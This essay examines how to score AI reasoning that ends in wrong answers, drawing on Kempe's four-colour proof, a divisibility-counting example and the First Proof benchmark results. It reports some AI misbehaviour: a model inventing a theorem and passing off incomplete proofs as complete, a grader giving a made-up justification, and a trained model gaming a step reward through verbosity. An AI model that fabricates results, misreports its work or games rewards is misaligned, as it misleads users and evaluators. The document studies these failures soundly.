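# Measuring the usefulness of AI reasoning that reaches wrong conclusions

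## How a wrong answer can still be useful

AI systems usually write out their steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer a hard question. Most widely used tests ignore the trace and check only whether the final answer matches a key. Under this method, called outcome scoring, a trace that ends in a wrong answer earns nothing, even if nine in ten of its steps are right. The alternative is partial credit, which gives some of the marks for work that is incomplete or partly wrong. The argument for partial credit is that wrong answers can help people, but they can also mislead, which is the argument against it. Mathematics has a well-documented example of both effects, from 1879.

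### Kempe's proof

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that he could colour a map of the English counties with four colours so that no neighbouring counties matched, and asked whether four would be enough for every map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that they would. The proof was wrong, but *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) shows that much of it was sound.

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and took one with the fewest countries. Euler's formula implies that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Removing that country leaves a smaller map, so four colours are enough for it. Kempe then had to show that the country could always be put back without needing a fifth colour.

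Kempe's argument is correct for a country with up to four neighbours. If it has three or fewer, at least one of the four colours is free. If it has four, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order, Kempe's new idea was to start at the red neighbour, follow every unbroken chain of red and green countries leading from it, and swap red and green throughout. This swap keeps the colouring legal. If no chain reaches the green neighbour, red is now free. If one does, it completes a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side frees blue.

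The error in Kempe's argument concerned a country with five neighbours. When those neighbours use all four colours, one colour, say red, appears twice. In his last case, Kempe made two swaps at once, red–yellow and red–green, to remove both reds. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which this fails. He wrote that "either transposition would remove a red, both may not remove both reds". The first swap turns some yellow countries red and the second turns some green countries red, so two red countries touch if one of those yellow countries borders one of those green ones.

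The same 1890 paper contains a proof that five colours are always enough. Dirac's 1963 obituary, *Percy John Heawood*, gives the argument. It starts as Kempe's does, with a smallest counterexample and a country that has five neighbours. Two of the five do not touch, because five countries on a plane cannot all border one another. Merging those two with the country in the middle gives a smaller map, so five colours are enough for it. When the merger is undone, the two neighbours have the same colour, so the five neighbours use at most four colours and a fifth is left for the middle. On this account, Heawood kept the structure of Kempe's argument but did not use the colour swaps. Rutherford (2026), in *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty*, gives a version that keeps the swaps too. With five colours available, the only hard case is when the five neighbours all have different colours, and a single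 swap is then enough because no colour appears twice.

Kempe's plan remained useful long after the proof failed. It was to find a set of arrangements such that every map must contain at least one of them and a smallest counterexample can contain none. Kempe's set consisted of countries with two, three, four and five sides, and the proof handled all but the five-sided case correctly. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used the same plan and the same colour swap to prove the theorem in 1976, with 1,936 arrangements and, by Rutherford's figure, about 1,200 hours of computer time. Sipka's *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* quotes them as writing in 1989 that Kempe's argument "contained most of the basic ideas that eventually led to the correct proof".

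The proof also misled mathematicians, who believed it for eleven years. Cayley, who had put the problem to the London Mathematical Society in 1878, did not raise it again. Sipka suggests that the flaw may have been hard to see because the paper is almost all prose and none of its sixteen simple diagrams applies the argument to a difficult map. Kempe missed the flaw too. According to East Tennessee State University's *Supplement. The Four-Color Theorem*, the simplified versions he published later correct minor errors but keep the fatal one. After Heawood's paper, Kempe reported the mistake to the London Mathematical Society and admitted that he could not fix it, according to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*.

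If Kempe had claimed to prove only the cases up to four neighbours and had left five open, his paper would have been an acknowledged partial result, which is an answer that openly states which part of the task remains unsolved. Readers would have had every useful idea in the paper without falsely believing that the four-colour theorem had been proved.

The example is limited because Kempe's conclusion was true. He would have got full marks on a test of only whether four colours suffice, but the task required a proof, and his proof failed. One famous case also shows only that a flawed argument can be valuable, not that flawed arguments usually are, and historians rarely write about the ones that led nowhere.

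### Three traces for one question

A much smaller problem makes the choices in scoring easier to see. How many integers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by 3 or 5? There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5. Adding the two numbers counts the 66 multiples of 15 twice, so the answer is 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. Mathematicians call this inclusion–exclusion. The three traces below depart from it.

| Trace | Working | Final answer |
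|---|---|---|
| A | 333 + 200 − 67 | 466 |
| B | 333 + 200 | 533 |
| C | 1000 × 7/15 = 466.67, rounded up | 467 |

Trace A uses the right method but makes one rounding error. Dividing 1000 by 15 gives 66.67, which the trace rounds up to 67, although there are only 66 multiples of 15 up to 1000. Anyone who checks that division can correct the answer in seconds. But the wrong answer, 466, looks as plausible as the correct one, 467, so a reader has little reason to check.

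Trace B does not subtract the overlap between its two counts. Both counts are correct, and their sum, 533, is an upper limit on the answer, though the trace presents it as the answer. Readers who know inclusion–exclusion will see the missing step at once, but others may learn a faulty method and use it on the next problem.

Trace C is harder to judge because its answer is right but its reasoning has a gap. Seven of every fifteen consecutive integers are divisible by 3 or 5, so the fraction 7/15 is exact over whole blocks of fifteen. But 1000 is not a whole number of blocks, and nothing in the trace justifies the rounding. For the integers from 1 to 8, the same method gives 3.73, which rounds to 4, but the true count is 3 (the numbers 3, 5 and 6). The rounding goes wrong for four of the fifteen possible remainders, so a handful of such questions could easily fail to expose the fault. Counting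 the leftover integers separately fixes the method. The 66 whole blocks contain 462 of the numbers, and the ten integers left over, 991 to 1000, contain five more.

Real traces fall into the same patterns. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, reports that 66 of 996 traces with correct final answers had process scores of 3 or below. It calls these "lucky guesses", and Trace C is similar. *TRACE* (2026), a method for scoring the structure of an argument, uses the category "false positive" for sound reasoning with an arithmetic mistake in the final step. Trace A roughly fits this category. The name makes sense if the score is meant to predict correct answers, but someone who wants to reward good reasoning would say that the method had worked as intended.

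### What a score can measure

The final answer is the easiest thing to score, and scoring it alone gives Traces A and B zero and Trace C full marks. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes outcome scoring as simple, objective and comparable across models. The survey also notes that outcome scoring cannot distinguish sound reasoning from memorised answers, spurious correlations or errors that happen to cancel.

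Process-based scoring grades the steps of a trace, either alongside the final result or instead of it. A step is valid if it follows from what came before it and from true premises. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) sets a stricter test for a whole trace, whose steps must be correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Traces A and B both fail that test, so telling them apart requires grading by degree. This is usually done with a rubric, a written list of what earns or loses points. In the rubric of *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, graders give up to 7 points for the share of reference steps that a trace covers and 3 for a correct answer, so a trace with a wrong answer can earn at most 7 out of 10. They then deduct points for repetition, for the first critical error and for lack of rigour.

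Counting bad steps is hard because models often try an approach, abandon it and start again. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the steps in a trace depend on one another, reports that 79.6% of errors had no connection to the final answer, and that another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct. A rubric that deducts points for every error would therefore mostly penalise abandoned attempts. The final answer can also bias how a grader judges the steps. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a model that graded a solution with its steps in scrambled order. The grader solved the problem afresh, confirmed the final answer and did not penalise the scrambling. In another case, the grader identified the wrong order but still awarded full marks, with a made-up justification. These two cases don't show how often this happens, but they show how a score meant to measure the process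 can end up measuring the outcome.

The effect on a reader is a separate matter, and no inspection of the trace alone can settle it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) distinguishes evidence about whether a system solved the task, what reasoning it expressed, whether the steps were valid, what resources it used and how its efficiency compares with that of humans. What happened to the person who read the output is not on that list. Measuring it takes people:

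- Benefit over no AI is how much better a person does on a task with the AI's output than without it. If 60 readers in 100 would count correctly unaided and 50 do so after reading Trace B, the benefit is minus 10 percentage points.
- Team performance is the accuracy or speed of a person working with an AI system. It can be high while the benefit is nil, if the person would have done as well alone.
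- Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, as mathematicians did with Kempe's.

The result depends on the reader as much as on the trace. Trace B might set a schoolchild back a week without delaying a number theorist at all.

Finally, a trace may be evidence about the model that produced it. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer, whether or not the reasoning is valid. A model might recall 467 from its training data and then write out a fully valid inclusion–exclusion argument that played no part in producing the answer. Another might write Trace C because it really did multiply and round, in which case the trace would be faithful even though the argument is poor. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* warns that being able to score the steps does not establish that they represent the computation inside the model.

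### Scoring a system and training it

An evaluation scores a finished system on a set of tasks and leaves the system unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A rubric that is harmless in an evaluation can therefore be harmful in training. Suppose a grader gives half marks to anything with the form of inclusion–exclusion. This inflates some scores in an evaluation, but over thousands of training attempts it can teach the model to produce that form without sound reasoning behind it.

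Rewarding steps changes what models write. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares process and outcome rewards for small language models learning mathematics (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check). A mixture of nine parts process reward to one part outcome reward gave the best trace validity, 0.60, and 84% of the steps earned a positive process reward. Training on outcomes alone gave shorter traces that matched the reference steps less well. The comparison uses only 45 questions, and the 84% is weaker evidence than it looks because the model was trained on the same process reward.

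The two uses partly overlap, because developers compare versions of a model on evaluations and keep the ones that score well. This selection creates the same kind of pressure, but more slowly.

### Four views and where they part

People who have thought about credit for wrong answers tend towards one of four positions.

- Only a correct result should count, because a user who needs the right number cannot use a wrong one, and correctness is what a grader can check most dependably.
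- Sound steps deserve credit, because they distinguish a system that nearly solved the problem from one that had no idea.
- Credit should follow measured benefit to people, whatever the answer key or the rubric makes of the trace.
- Credit for wrong answers rewards persuasive mistakes, because what earns it is often what makes an error hard to spot.

This dispute is partly about what evaluations are for, but much of it depends on facts. If graders cannot reliably tell Trace A from Trace B, or Trace C from a proper derivation, then they cannot reliably give credit for sound steps. If people who read a trace with a wrong ending do worse than people with no AI, then giving credit only for measured benefit means giving none to most such traces, and supporters of that approach end up near the sceptics in practice. Time matters as well, since a wrong answer that supplies a good method may save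 an hour or may take two hours to check. It is also unclear how closely the written reasoning must match the model's real reasoning. Someone repairing Trace A needs only the text, but predicting whether the model will make the same slip tomorrow requires knowing how it produced the 67.

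## The view that only a correct result should count

The counting problem has one right answer, 467. Comparing a system's answer with it takes no judgement, so two graders will always agree. The answer key has to be right, though, and on very hard questions it may not be. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by the research group Epoch AI of FrontierMath, a collection of 350 difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems, revised 135 and removed 12. That error rate is high, but once someone corrects a faulty key, a machine can rescore every old answer.

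Disputes about partial marks are harder to settle. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two policies for grading proofs. Its policy for olympiad solutions treats leaving out a nontrivial argument as a substantial error, even when the intended strategy is clear. Its policy for research-level proofs treats the same omission as minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has shown that the route fails. Both policies are reasonable, but they can lead to different grades for the same proof. Trace B is a smaller example of the problem. One grader might give it two marks out of three for getting two of the three counts right, while another might give it nothing because the question is meant to test subtracting the overlap.

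Wrong answers also take time to read, especially long proofs. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helps run the First Proof series of tests, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task", as Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

Outcome scoring gives Traces A and B zero and Trace C full marks, which looks unfair to A and generous to C. Its supporters can answer that one question is too few. Suppose a system always uses Trace C's method, and the test picks the upper limit at random. The method works for 11 of the 15 possible remainders, so the system gets one question right with probability 73%, five in a row with probability 21% and ten in a row with probability 4.5%. More questions would also separate A from B. A system that knows inclusion–exclusion but sometimes rounds badly will get most of them right, while one that never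 subtracts the overlap will fail whenever the limit is 15 or more. Supporters can therefore argue that partial credit only gets from one question the information that a longer test would provide anyway.

### Charging for wrong answers

Plain outcome scoring rewards guessing. A wrong answer and a blank both score zero, so a system with any chance of being right should answer. Models already produce confident errors without this incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) reports that when three popular language models were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the correct title or year. The paper also shows that training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none.

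One remedy keeps outcome scoring but charges for wrong answers and leaves abstention at zero. Let a right answer score 1 and a wrong one lose t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the test-setter chooses. If the system's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Putting both terms over 1 − t gives [p(1 − t) − t(1 − p)]/(1 − t). The products of p and t cancel, which leaves

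(p − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive, so the expected score from answering is positive only if p exceeds t. If t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A system with p = 0.6 then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. With no penalty, its expected score would be 0.6, and it should always answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0.9 |
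|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | 0 |

Choosing t means deciding how harmful a wrong answer is. At 0.75, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, which might suit a drug dosage but would be much too harsh for a list of research ideas. The rule also works only if the system can estimate p. A system that estimates 90% but is right 60% of the time will answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The score therefore depends on both accuracy and calibration, though a user presumably wants both.

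With a penalty of 3, Traces A and B each score −3, because the penalty is the same for a rounding slip and a missing idea. If Trace B had given 533 as an upper limit from which the overlap still had to be subtracted, that would have been an acknowledged partial result, which a test-setter can treat as an abstention, without penalty. First Proof adopted this rule in October 2026, after a June test without it.

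### First Proof in June 2026

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but have not published. In a pilot in February 2026, the organisers released ten problems, let anyone try them for a week and did not grade the results. Some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

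Each of the ten new problems had a human proof of at most eight pages. In April the contributors tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of them. The four systems tested afterwards were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. A harness is software that calls a model many times, divides up the work and checks it. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help.

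Two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system had produced it. They had four grades:

- essentially flawless, where any disagreement is about style
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct
- major revisions, for a flaw that needs significant work, although the strategy may be sound
- reject, for a strategy that nobody can clearly salvage.

When some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the organisers told them to imagine a mathematician from the field repairing the error. If the referee would trust the repair without reading it, the revisions were minor. A correct and comprehensible proof had to be graded minor revisions or better, however badly it was written or referenced. The editors then combined the referees' reports into one verdict for each solution and counted the top two grades as passes.

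| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors in OpenAI's service left it without a solution to Problem 6. Timeouts also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls. Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. With only ten problems, the gap between ProofCouncil's six passes and the five for UCLA and OpenAI is too small to mean much.

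A pass count does not distinguish the three verdicts of "major revisions" from rejections. On Problem 10, about von Neumann algebras, a referee judged ProofCouncil's approach correct but estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix the write-up. On Problem 8, the UCLA harness left large gaps in two lemmas, but the referees thought an expert might build a full proof on its ideas. These proofs are wrong but have usable content, and the June scale ranked them above the rejected ones.

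### First Proof in October 2026

For the third batch, the organisers again used ten unpublished problems, this time with human proofs of up to twelve pages. They ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, with 24 hours for each and no human input. Thirty reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymous solutions. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work) separately, so poor attribution was no longer confused with poor mathematics.

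Two or three referees graded each submission for correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the pass mark as 0.5. Wrong solutions could score below zero, while blanks and acknowledged partial results scored zero (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, *From Solvers to Research*, 2026). First Proof (2026) said in its announcement of the results that the negative scores were meant to encourage systems to output no answer rather than an incorrect one.

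| System | Main model | Problems passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The models in the table come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. Humanize, the only entrant built on an open-weight model, cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted had major errors. Good mathematics was sometimes poorly explained, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. Referees found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions but in only four of GPT-6 Astra's.

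The problems, the models and the scoring all changed between the two tests, so the results are hard to read as one series. Jiang and colleagues, nine of whom worked on UCLA's June entry, advise against combining the batches into a single success rate. First Proof nevertheless compared the tests in its announcement, crediting ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model with two more correct answers each than in June. For OpenAI, that fits the June verdicts, which rose from five passes to seven. ProofCouncil had six passes in June, so the figure fits only if it also gets credit for Problem 6, where it produced nothing.

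### Honest gaps and false claims

The June grading did not distinguish a system that admitted failure from one that did not. None of the four systems solved Problem 4, in metric geometry. ProofCouncil made some real progress beyond the published literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The theorem does not appear in that paper. The model had invented it, and it was essentially the statement the model had to prove. The editors rejected both solutions.

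All three systems also got the same verdict on Problem 5, which concerned a randomly driven differential equation. The UCLA harness and Momus both marked their own proofs as incomplete. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its proof as complete, but the proof relied on a misquoted result that holds almost everywhere, not everywhere as the proof required. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

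On October's scale, the honest solutions would have scored zero and the false claims could have scored below zero. The difference makes sense if the score is meant to include a solution's effect on its reader. Readers of an acknowledged partial result know which part to rely on and where to stop. If a solution falsely claims a full proof, they have to find the error themselves, and will believe a falsehood if they miss it. Kempe's readers missed his error for eleven years, and October's rule would have given him a reason to claim only the cases he had proved.

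If only a finished proof is worth having, an unfinished one should score zero. Another reason is practical, because partial results vary enormously. On Problem 4, the UCLA harness gave a very long proof of a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. On Problem 5, the part that Momus proved was simple and already known. If such work received marks, a system could collect them by restating textbook material and admitting that the proof was incomplete, and referees would have to read it all to decide how much was new. Scoring all partial results at zero avoids that dispute, but it gives ProofCouncil's progress on Problem 4 the same score as an empty page. October's rule therefore discouraged systems from bluffing but gave them no reason to report partial progress.

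The incentive not to bluff was also weaker than it looks. If a perfect proof scores 1 and a hopeless one −1, the penalty is 1 and the threshold t is 0.5, so a system trying to raise its average should submit only when it is more likely right than wrong. First Proof's headline figure, however, was the number of problems passed, where −1 and 0 count the same. Siege declined to submit solutions to five problems and passed three of the other five. MerLean passed four and finished ahead of it.

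A penalty would have reversed that order. If MerLean submitted all ten solutions and each submission that did not pass lost x points, MerLean would score 4 − 6x and Siege 3 − 2x. Siege would lead if x were more than 0.25, which corresponds to a threshold of only 0.2. This calculation is cruder than averaging the referees' marks, which could range from −1 to 1. Still, anyone who thinks a wrong proof does more than a quarter as much harm as a right one does good should prefer Siege's record, although the published ranking puts MerLean ahead.

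### When every system fails

An all-or-nothing score cannot distinguish between systems that all score zero. On Problem 4, for example, four zeros hide the difference between ProofCouncil's progress and a made-up theorem. This limitation gets worse as tasks get harder. In *RetroChessBench* (2026), a benchmark in which systems reconstruct the history of chess positions, 40 of 48 final answers failed. The benchmark in *PACE* (2026) includes open conjectures as well as 51 tasks with known proofs, and every system may well fail on an open conjecture.

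Another example is Humanize, which scored 0 out of 10 in October. The reviewers had to read its failed proofs to place it below GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, because a model with almost any level of ability below the pass mark could get that score. First Proof now plans to test models with downloadable weights separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

The usual reply is to set easier questions until some systems pass. This works for arithmetic, where questions are easy to write and a few hundred of graded difficulty will rank almost any set of systems. It is harder in research mathematics, where each batch needs ten unpublished results and thirty experts. Easier questions also measure something else, so scores on undergraduate exercises are little help in judging which system is closest to solving Problem 4.

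A supporter of outcome scoring can also argue that "closest" has no clear meaning until somebody solves the problem. Historians can see that Kempe was close because Appel and Haken later used his plan, but Heawood could not have known that in 1890. This argument is fair for open problems but weaker for First Proof, where the referees had a complete human proof to compare with. They could say that ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 4 contained some of the author's ideas but not the most novel one.

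### One gap in a sound approach

The other complaint is that outcome scoring gives no credit to a good argument with a single gap. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 relied on a claim that it wrongly said was in the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof and came up with some ideas for one. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, but the editors rejected the solution. A pass count gives it the same score as the Momus solution to the same problem, which tried to prove a false statement and contained sentences the referees could not parse.

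But the gap in a flawed solution is often the hard part. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the June solutions often worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and passed over the most difficult ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 8 spent pages on easy material and gave the crucial step one vague paragraph. A grader who counted valid steps would have given it high marks even though it avoided the main difficulty. This seems to be the best argument for counting only correct results, and anyone who proposes giving credit for sound steps has to answer it. The June grading partly did, because grades depended on how hard the flaw was to repair, regardless of how many lines around it were correct.

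Outcome scoring of proofs already includes some partial credit. Twelve of the 17 passes in June were for solutions that needed minor revisions. Some of those had only citation problems, but the grade also covered mathematical errors that were easy to fix, and October's pass mark allowed for such errors too. Howlett describes the June threshold as "somewhat murky" and gives the best system's score as six or seven. Moving from partial marks to pass or fail therefore concentrates the dispute about gaps at one boundary, where a small disagreement between referees can decide whether a whole problem counts.

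Whether an answer is complete can be a matter of degree, and on Problem 3 a partial answer was good enough, provided that it was correct and new. The problem asked for which values of a probability a certain inequality always holds, and its contributors had an answer only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil passed after proving the inequality for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of fractions, and finding counterexamples for every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Momus proved the inequality for the same 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but added a false conjecture that no other values work apart from 0, and the editors rejected its solution.

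Formal proof removes most of this uncertainty, because a program checks every step and a proof in a language such as Lean either passes or fails. The formal statement may still not match the question, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a translation can pass the checker while changing the meaning of the original. Formal checking also doesn't help in judging a proof that fails. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which covers a contest that accepted formal proofs, computer algebra and ordinary prose, kept a "Partial" class between "Correct" and "Major Issues". This class could include code that compiled and reached a significant step towards a proof.

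Supporters of outcome scoring need not object to such a class if it stays out of the main score. *RetroChessBench* treats exact answers and complete proofs as its primary results and reports a partial-credit score separately. Readers who need a finished answer can look at the success rate, while the partial-credit score is available to developers whose systems never succeed. Keeping the two scores separate is harder in training, where an algorithm usually needs a single reward. *RetroChessBench* uses the partial-credit score as the reward, so a system can earn some reward for sound deductions that end in a wrong answer.

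## The view that sound steps deserve credit

Suppose a developer has two models that fail the counting problem, one by writing Trace A and the other by writing Trace B. One model needs to divide more carefully and the other needs to learn inclusion–exclusion, but outcome scoring gives both zero. Supporters of outcome scoring point out that a longer test would distinguish the models, but the developer would still have to find out why each one fails. The developer can do that in a minute by reading the two traces.

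Munachiso Nwadike and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a correct answer can come from reasoning, memory or a loose association between words, and that accuracy does not show which. For example, on a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go to be where the people are, a model can pick "populated areas" because the words go together, without working anything out. A model trained on three school mathematics questions may have to reason through a fourth, but one trained on 10,000 may only be completing a familiar pattern. They therefore rank claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. Answers alone are the weakest evidence, unchecked traces are slightly better, and a claim that a model reasons well requires checking the steps.

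That is a good argument for checking traces, but it doesn't follow that wrong answers should earn marks. The developer could record the errors separately and still use an all-or-nothing score.

The case for crediting sound steps is clearer in training. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares several attempts by a model at a problem in which Mary and Jenna each roll a twenty-sided die. Mary wins if her number is a factor of Jenna's, and Jenna wins if hers is a factor of Mary's. Both win only when the numbers are equal, which can happen in 20 ways. One wrong attempt worked out that the numbers must be equal but made a final off-by-one slip. Another used an irrelevant method from the start. Training on outcomes gives every word of both attempts the same reward, so it discourages the sound idea in the first as strongly as the irrelevant method in the second. It also gives equal rewards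 to two attempts that reached 20, although only one of them had a sound argument.

### Counting valid steps

The simplest way to give credit is to split a trace into steps, mark each one valid or invalid, and report the share that are valid. If v is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, a trace with T steps scores

(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) / T.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* averages this share over many problems and calls the result the step validity rate. It also defines a stricter score that multiplies the v's, so one invalid step gives the whole trace a zero. Traces A, B and C all get zero on this score. We have to write out the steps to find each trace's share.

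| Step | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 333 multiples of 3 (valid) | There are 333 multiples of 3 (valid) | Seven in every fifteen consecutive integers qualify (valid) |
| 2 | There are 200 multiples of 5 (valid) | There are 200 multiples of 5 (valid) | 1000 × 7/15 = 466.67 (valid) |
| 3 | Adding these counts multiples of 15 twice, so subtract them once (valid) | So the answer is 333 + 200 = 533 (invalid) | So the answer is 467 (invalid, because nothing justifies rounding up) |
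| 4 | There are 67 multiples of 15 (invalid) | | |
| 5 | So the answer is 333 + 200 − 67 = 466 (invalid, because it relies on the 67) | | |

Traces B and C each get 2 out of 3, or 67%, while Trace A gets 3 out of 5, or 60%. Trace A, which has only a rounding slip, therefore scores below the trace that lacks the main idea.

One fix is to avoid marking a step wrong just because it uses an earlier wrong result. Xie and colleagues give their AI grader this instruction. The subtraction in Trace A's last step is correct, so under this rule the trace gets 4 out of 5, or 80%, and moves ahead of B.

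But the score still depends on how finely the trace splits its reasoning into steps. Trace B could divide 1000 by 3 in one step and round down to 333 in another, then do the same for the multiples of 5. Four of its five steps would then be valid, and it would tie with A without showing any better understanding of the problem.

A model can learn the same trick during training. In the setting that Xie and colleagues prefer, each step earns 2 points if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and loses 1 point if the step itself is faulty. A sound step in a wrong answer therefore gets 0, while a faulty step in a right answer gets 1. A model with 7 billion parameters trained with this reward averaged 34.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.2% when trained on outcomes alone. When they raised the deduction for a faulty step from 1 point to 5 with a smaller model, it became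 verbose, collecting easy reward from long runs of simple, correct steps. Its accuracy on the AMC, a school competition, was 16.6%, compared with 23.9% with the smaller deduction.

### Stopping at the first error

A grader can also count the valid steps before the first invalid one. Trace A then gets 3, while B and C get 2 each. Later steps don't count, so the grader no longer has to decide whether to excuse them. This method favors long traces, but dividing by length to correct for that puts A back at 60%, behind the other two.

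The score also depends on the order of the steps. If Trace A had begun by counting the multiples of 15, its error would have come in step 1 and it would have scored zero for the same mathematics. The method makes most sense for derivations in which every step needs the one before. It also works badly when models try several approaches. Most of the errors in *ReasoningFlow* had no connection to the final answer, so the first error in a trace may well belong to an attempt that the model later abandoned.

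### Setting the marks in advance

A rubric avoids some of these problems because its writer decides beforehand what matters. For the counting problem, a seven-mark rubric might give:

- 1 mark for the 333 multiples of 3
- 1 mark for the 200 multiples of 5
- 3 marks for subtracting the overlap
- 1 mark for finding that the overlap is 66
- 1 mark for the final answer.

Trace A gets 5 marks and Trace B gets 2, no matter how their steps are divided. Trace C takes another route, so it needs its own scheme. If that scheme gave 3 marks for the seven-in-fifteen pattern, 3 for dealing with the ten leftover integers and 1 for the answer, C would get 4. Most teachers would probably accept ranking A first, C second and B third. But that order depends on giving the overlap three marks. A scheme writer who gave three marks to the final answer instead would put C well ahead of A.

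Weighting is also the best reply to the complaint that valid steps are often the easy ones, as they were in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to First Proof's Problem 8. If the rubric gives most of the marks for the crucial step, a solution earns very little for pages of easy material.

*PACE* scores answers to its six open problems in optimisation from 0 to 7, with low scores for limited correct content, middle scores for substantial partial progress, and 7 for a complete solution. One problem is to find the lowest possible value of a measure of the speed of BFGS, a standard method for finding the minimum of a function, and to determine whether any case attains it. A model answering in a single attempt proved that the value is always at least 1, but not that any case reaches 1. An AI grader and a human grader both gave this 4. The paper's research system, also called PACE, found a case that reaches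 1, and both graders gave it 7.

The scale can also distinguish between systems when all of them fail. Another of the six problems asks whether a particular logarithmic factor in a complexity bound is necessary. None of the three approaches settled it, so outcome scoring would have given them all zero. The single attempt proved no partial theorem and got 1 mark. A version that criticised and revised its answer four times got 2 marks for some algebraic comparisons. PACE built an example that gives a lower bound and got 3 marks from the AI grader and 4 from the human.

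For the 51 problems with known proofs, the benchmark uses a more detailed rubric. Each proof has 6 to 17 checkpoints with weights that add up to 100, and there are 331 checkpoints in all. An AI grader marks each checkpoint from 0 to 4, limits the credit for any checkpoint that depends on a failed one, and then deducts points for other gaps. Xie and colleagues excuse inherited errors, so the two rules would treat Trace A's last step in opposite ways. Excusing inherited errors helps someone training a model find the step that needs changing, while limiting credit for them helps someone judging a proof see how much of it is valid.

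*PACE* compares six systems on these problems, all built on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| System | Partial-credit score, out of 100 | Share of checkpoint weight fully proved | Complete proofs, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 75.2 | 61% | 20 |
| Iteris | 68.1 | 51% | 17 |
| Rethlas | 67.3 | 49% | 16 |
| QED | 62.2 | 41% | 9 |
| Model asked to check its own work | 60.9 | 44% | 14 |
| Model asked once | 59.3 | 41% | 11 |

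The two kinds of score mostly agree, but QED beats both simple uses of the model on partial credit while completing the fewest proofs. With 51 problems, a gap of two to five proofs could be chance. The pattern would also fit a system that gets partway through many proofs and finishes few. A reader who needs complete proofs would do better to ask the model to check its own work than to use QED.

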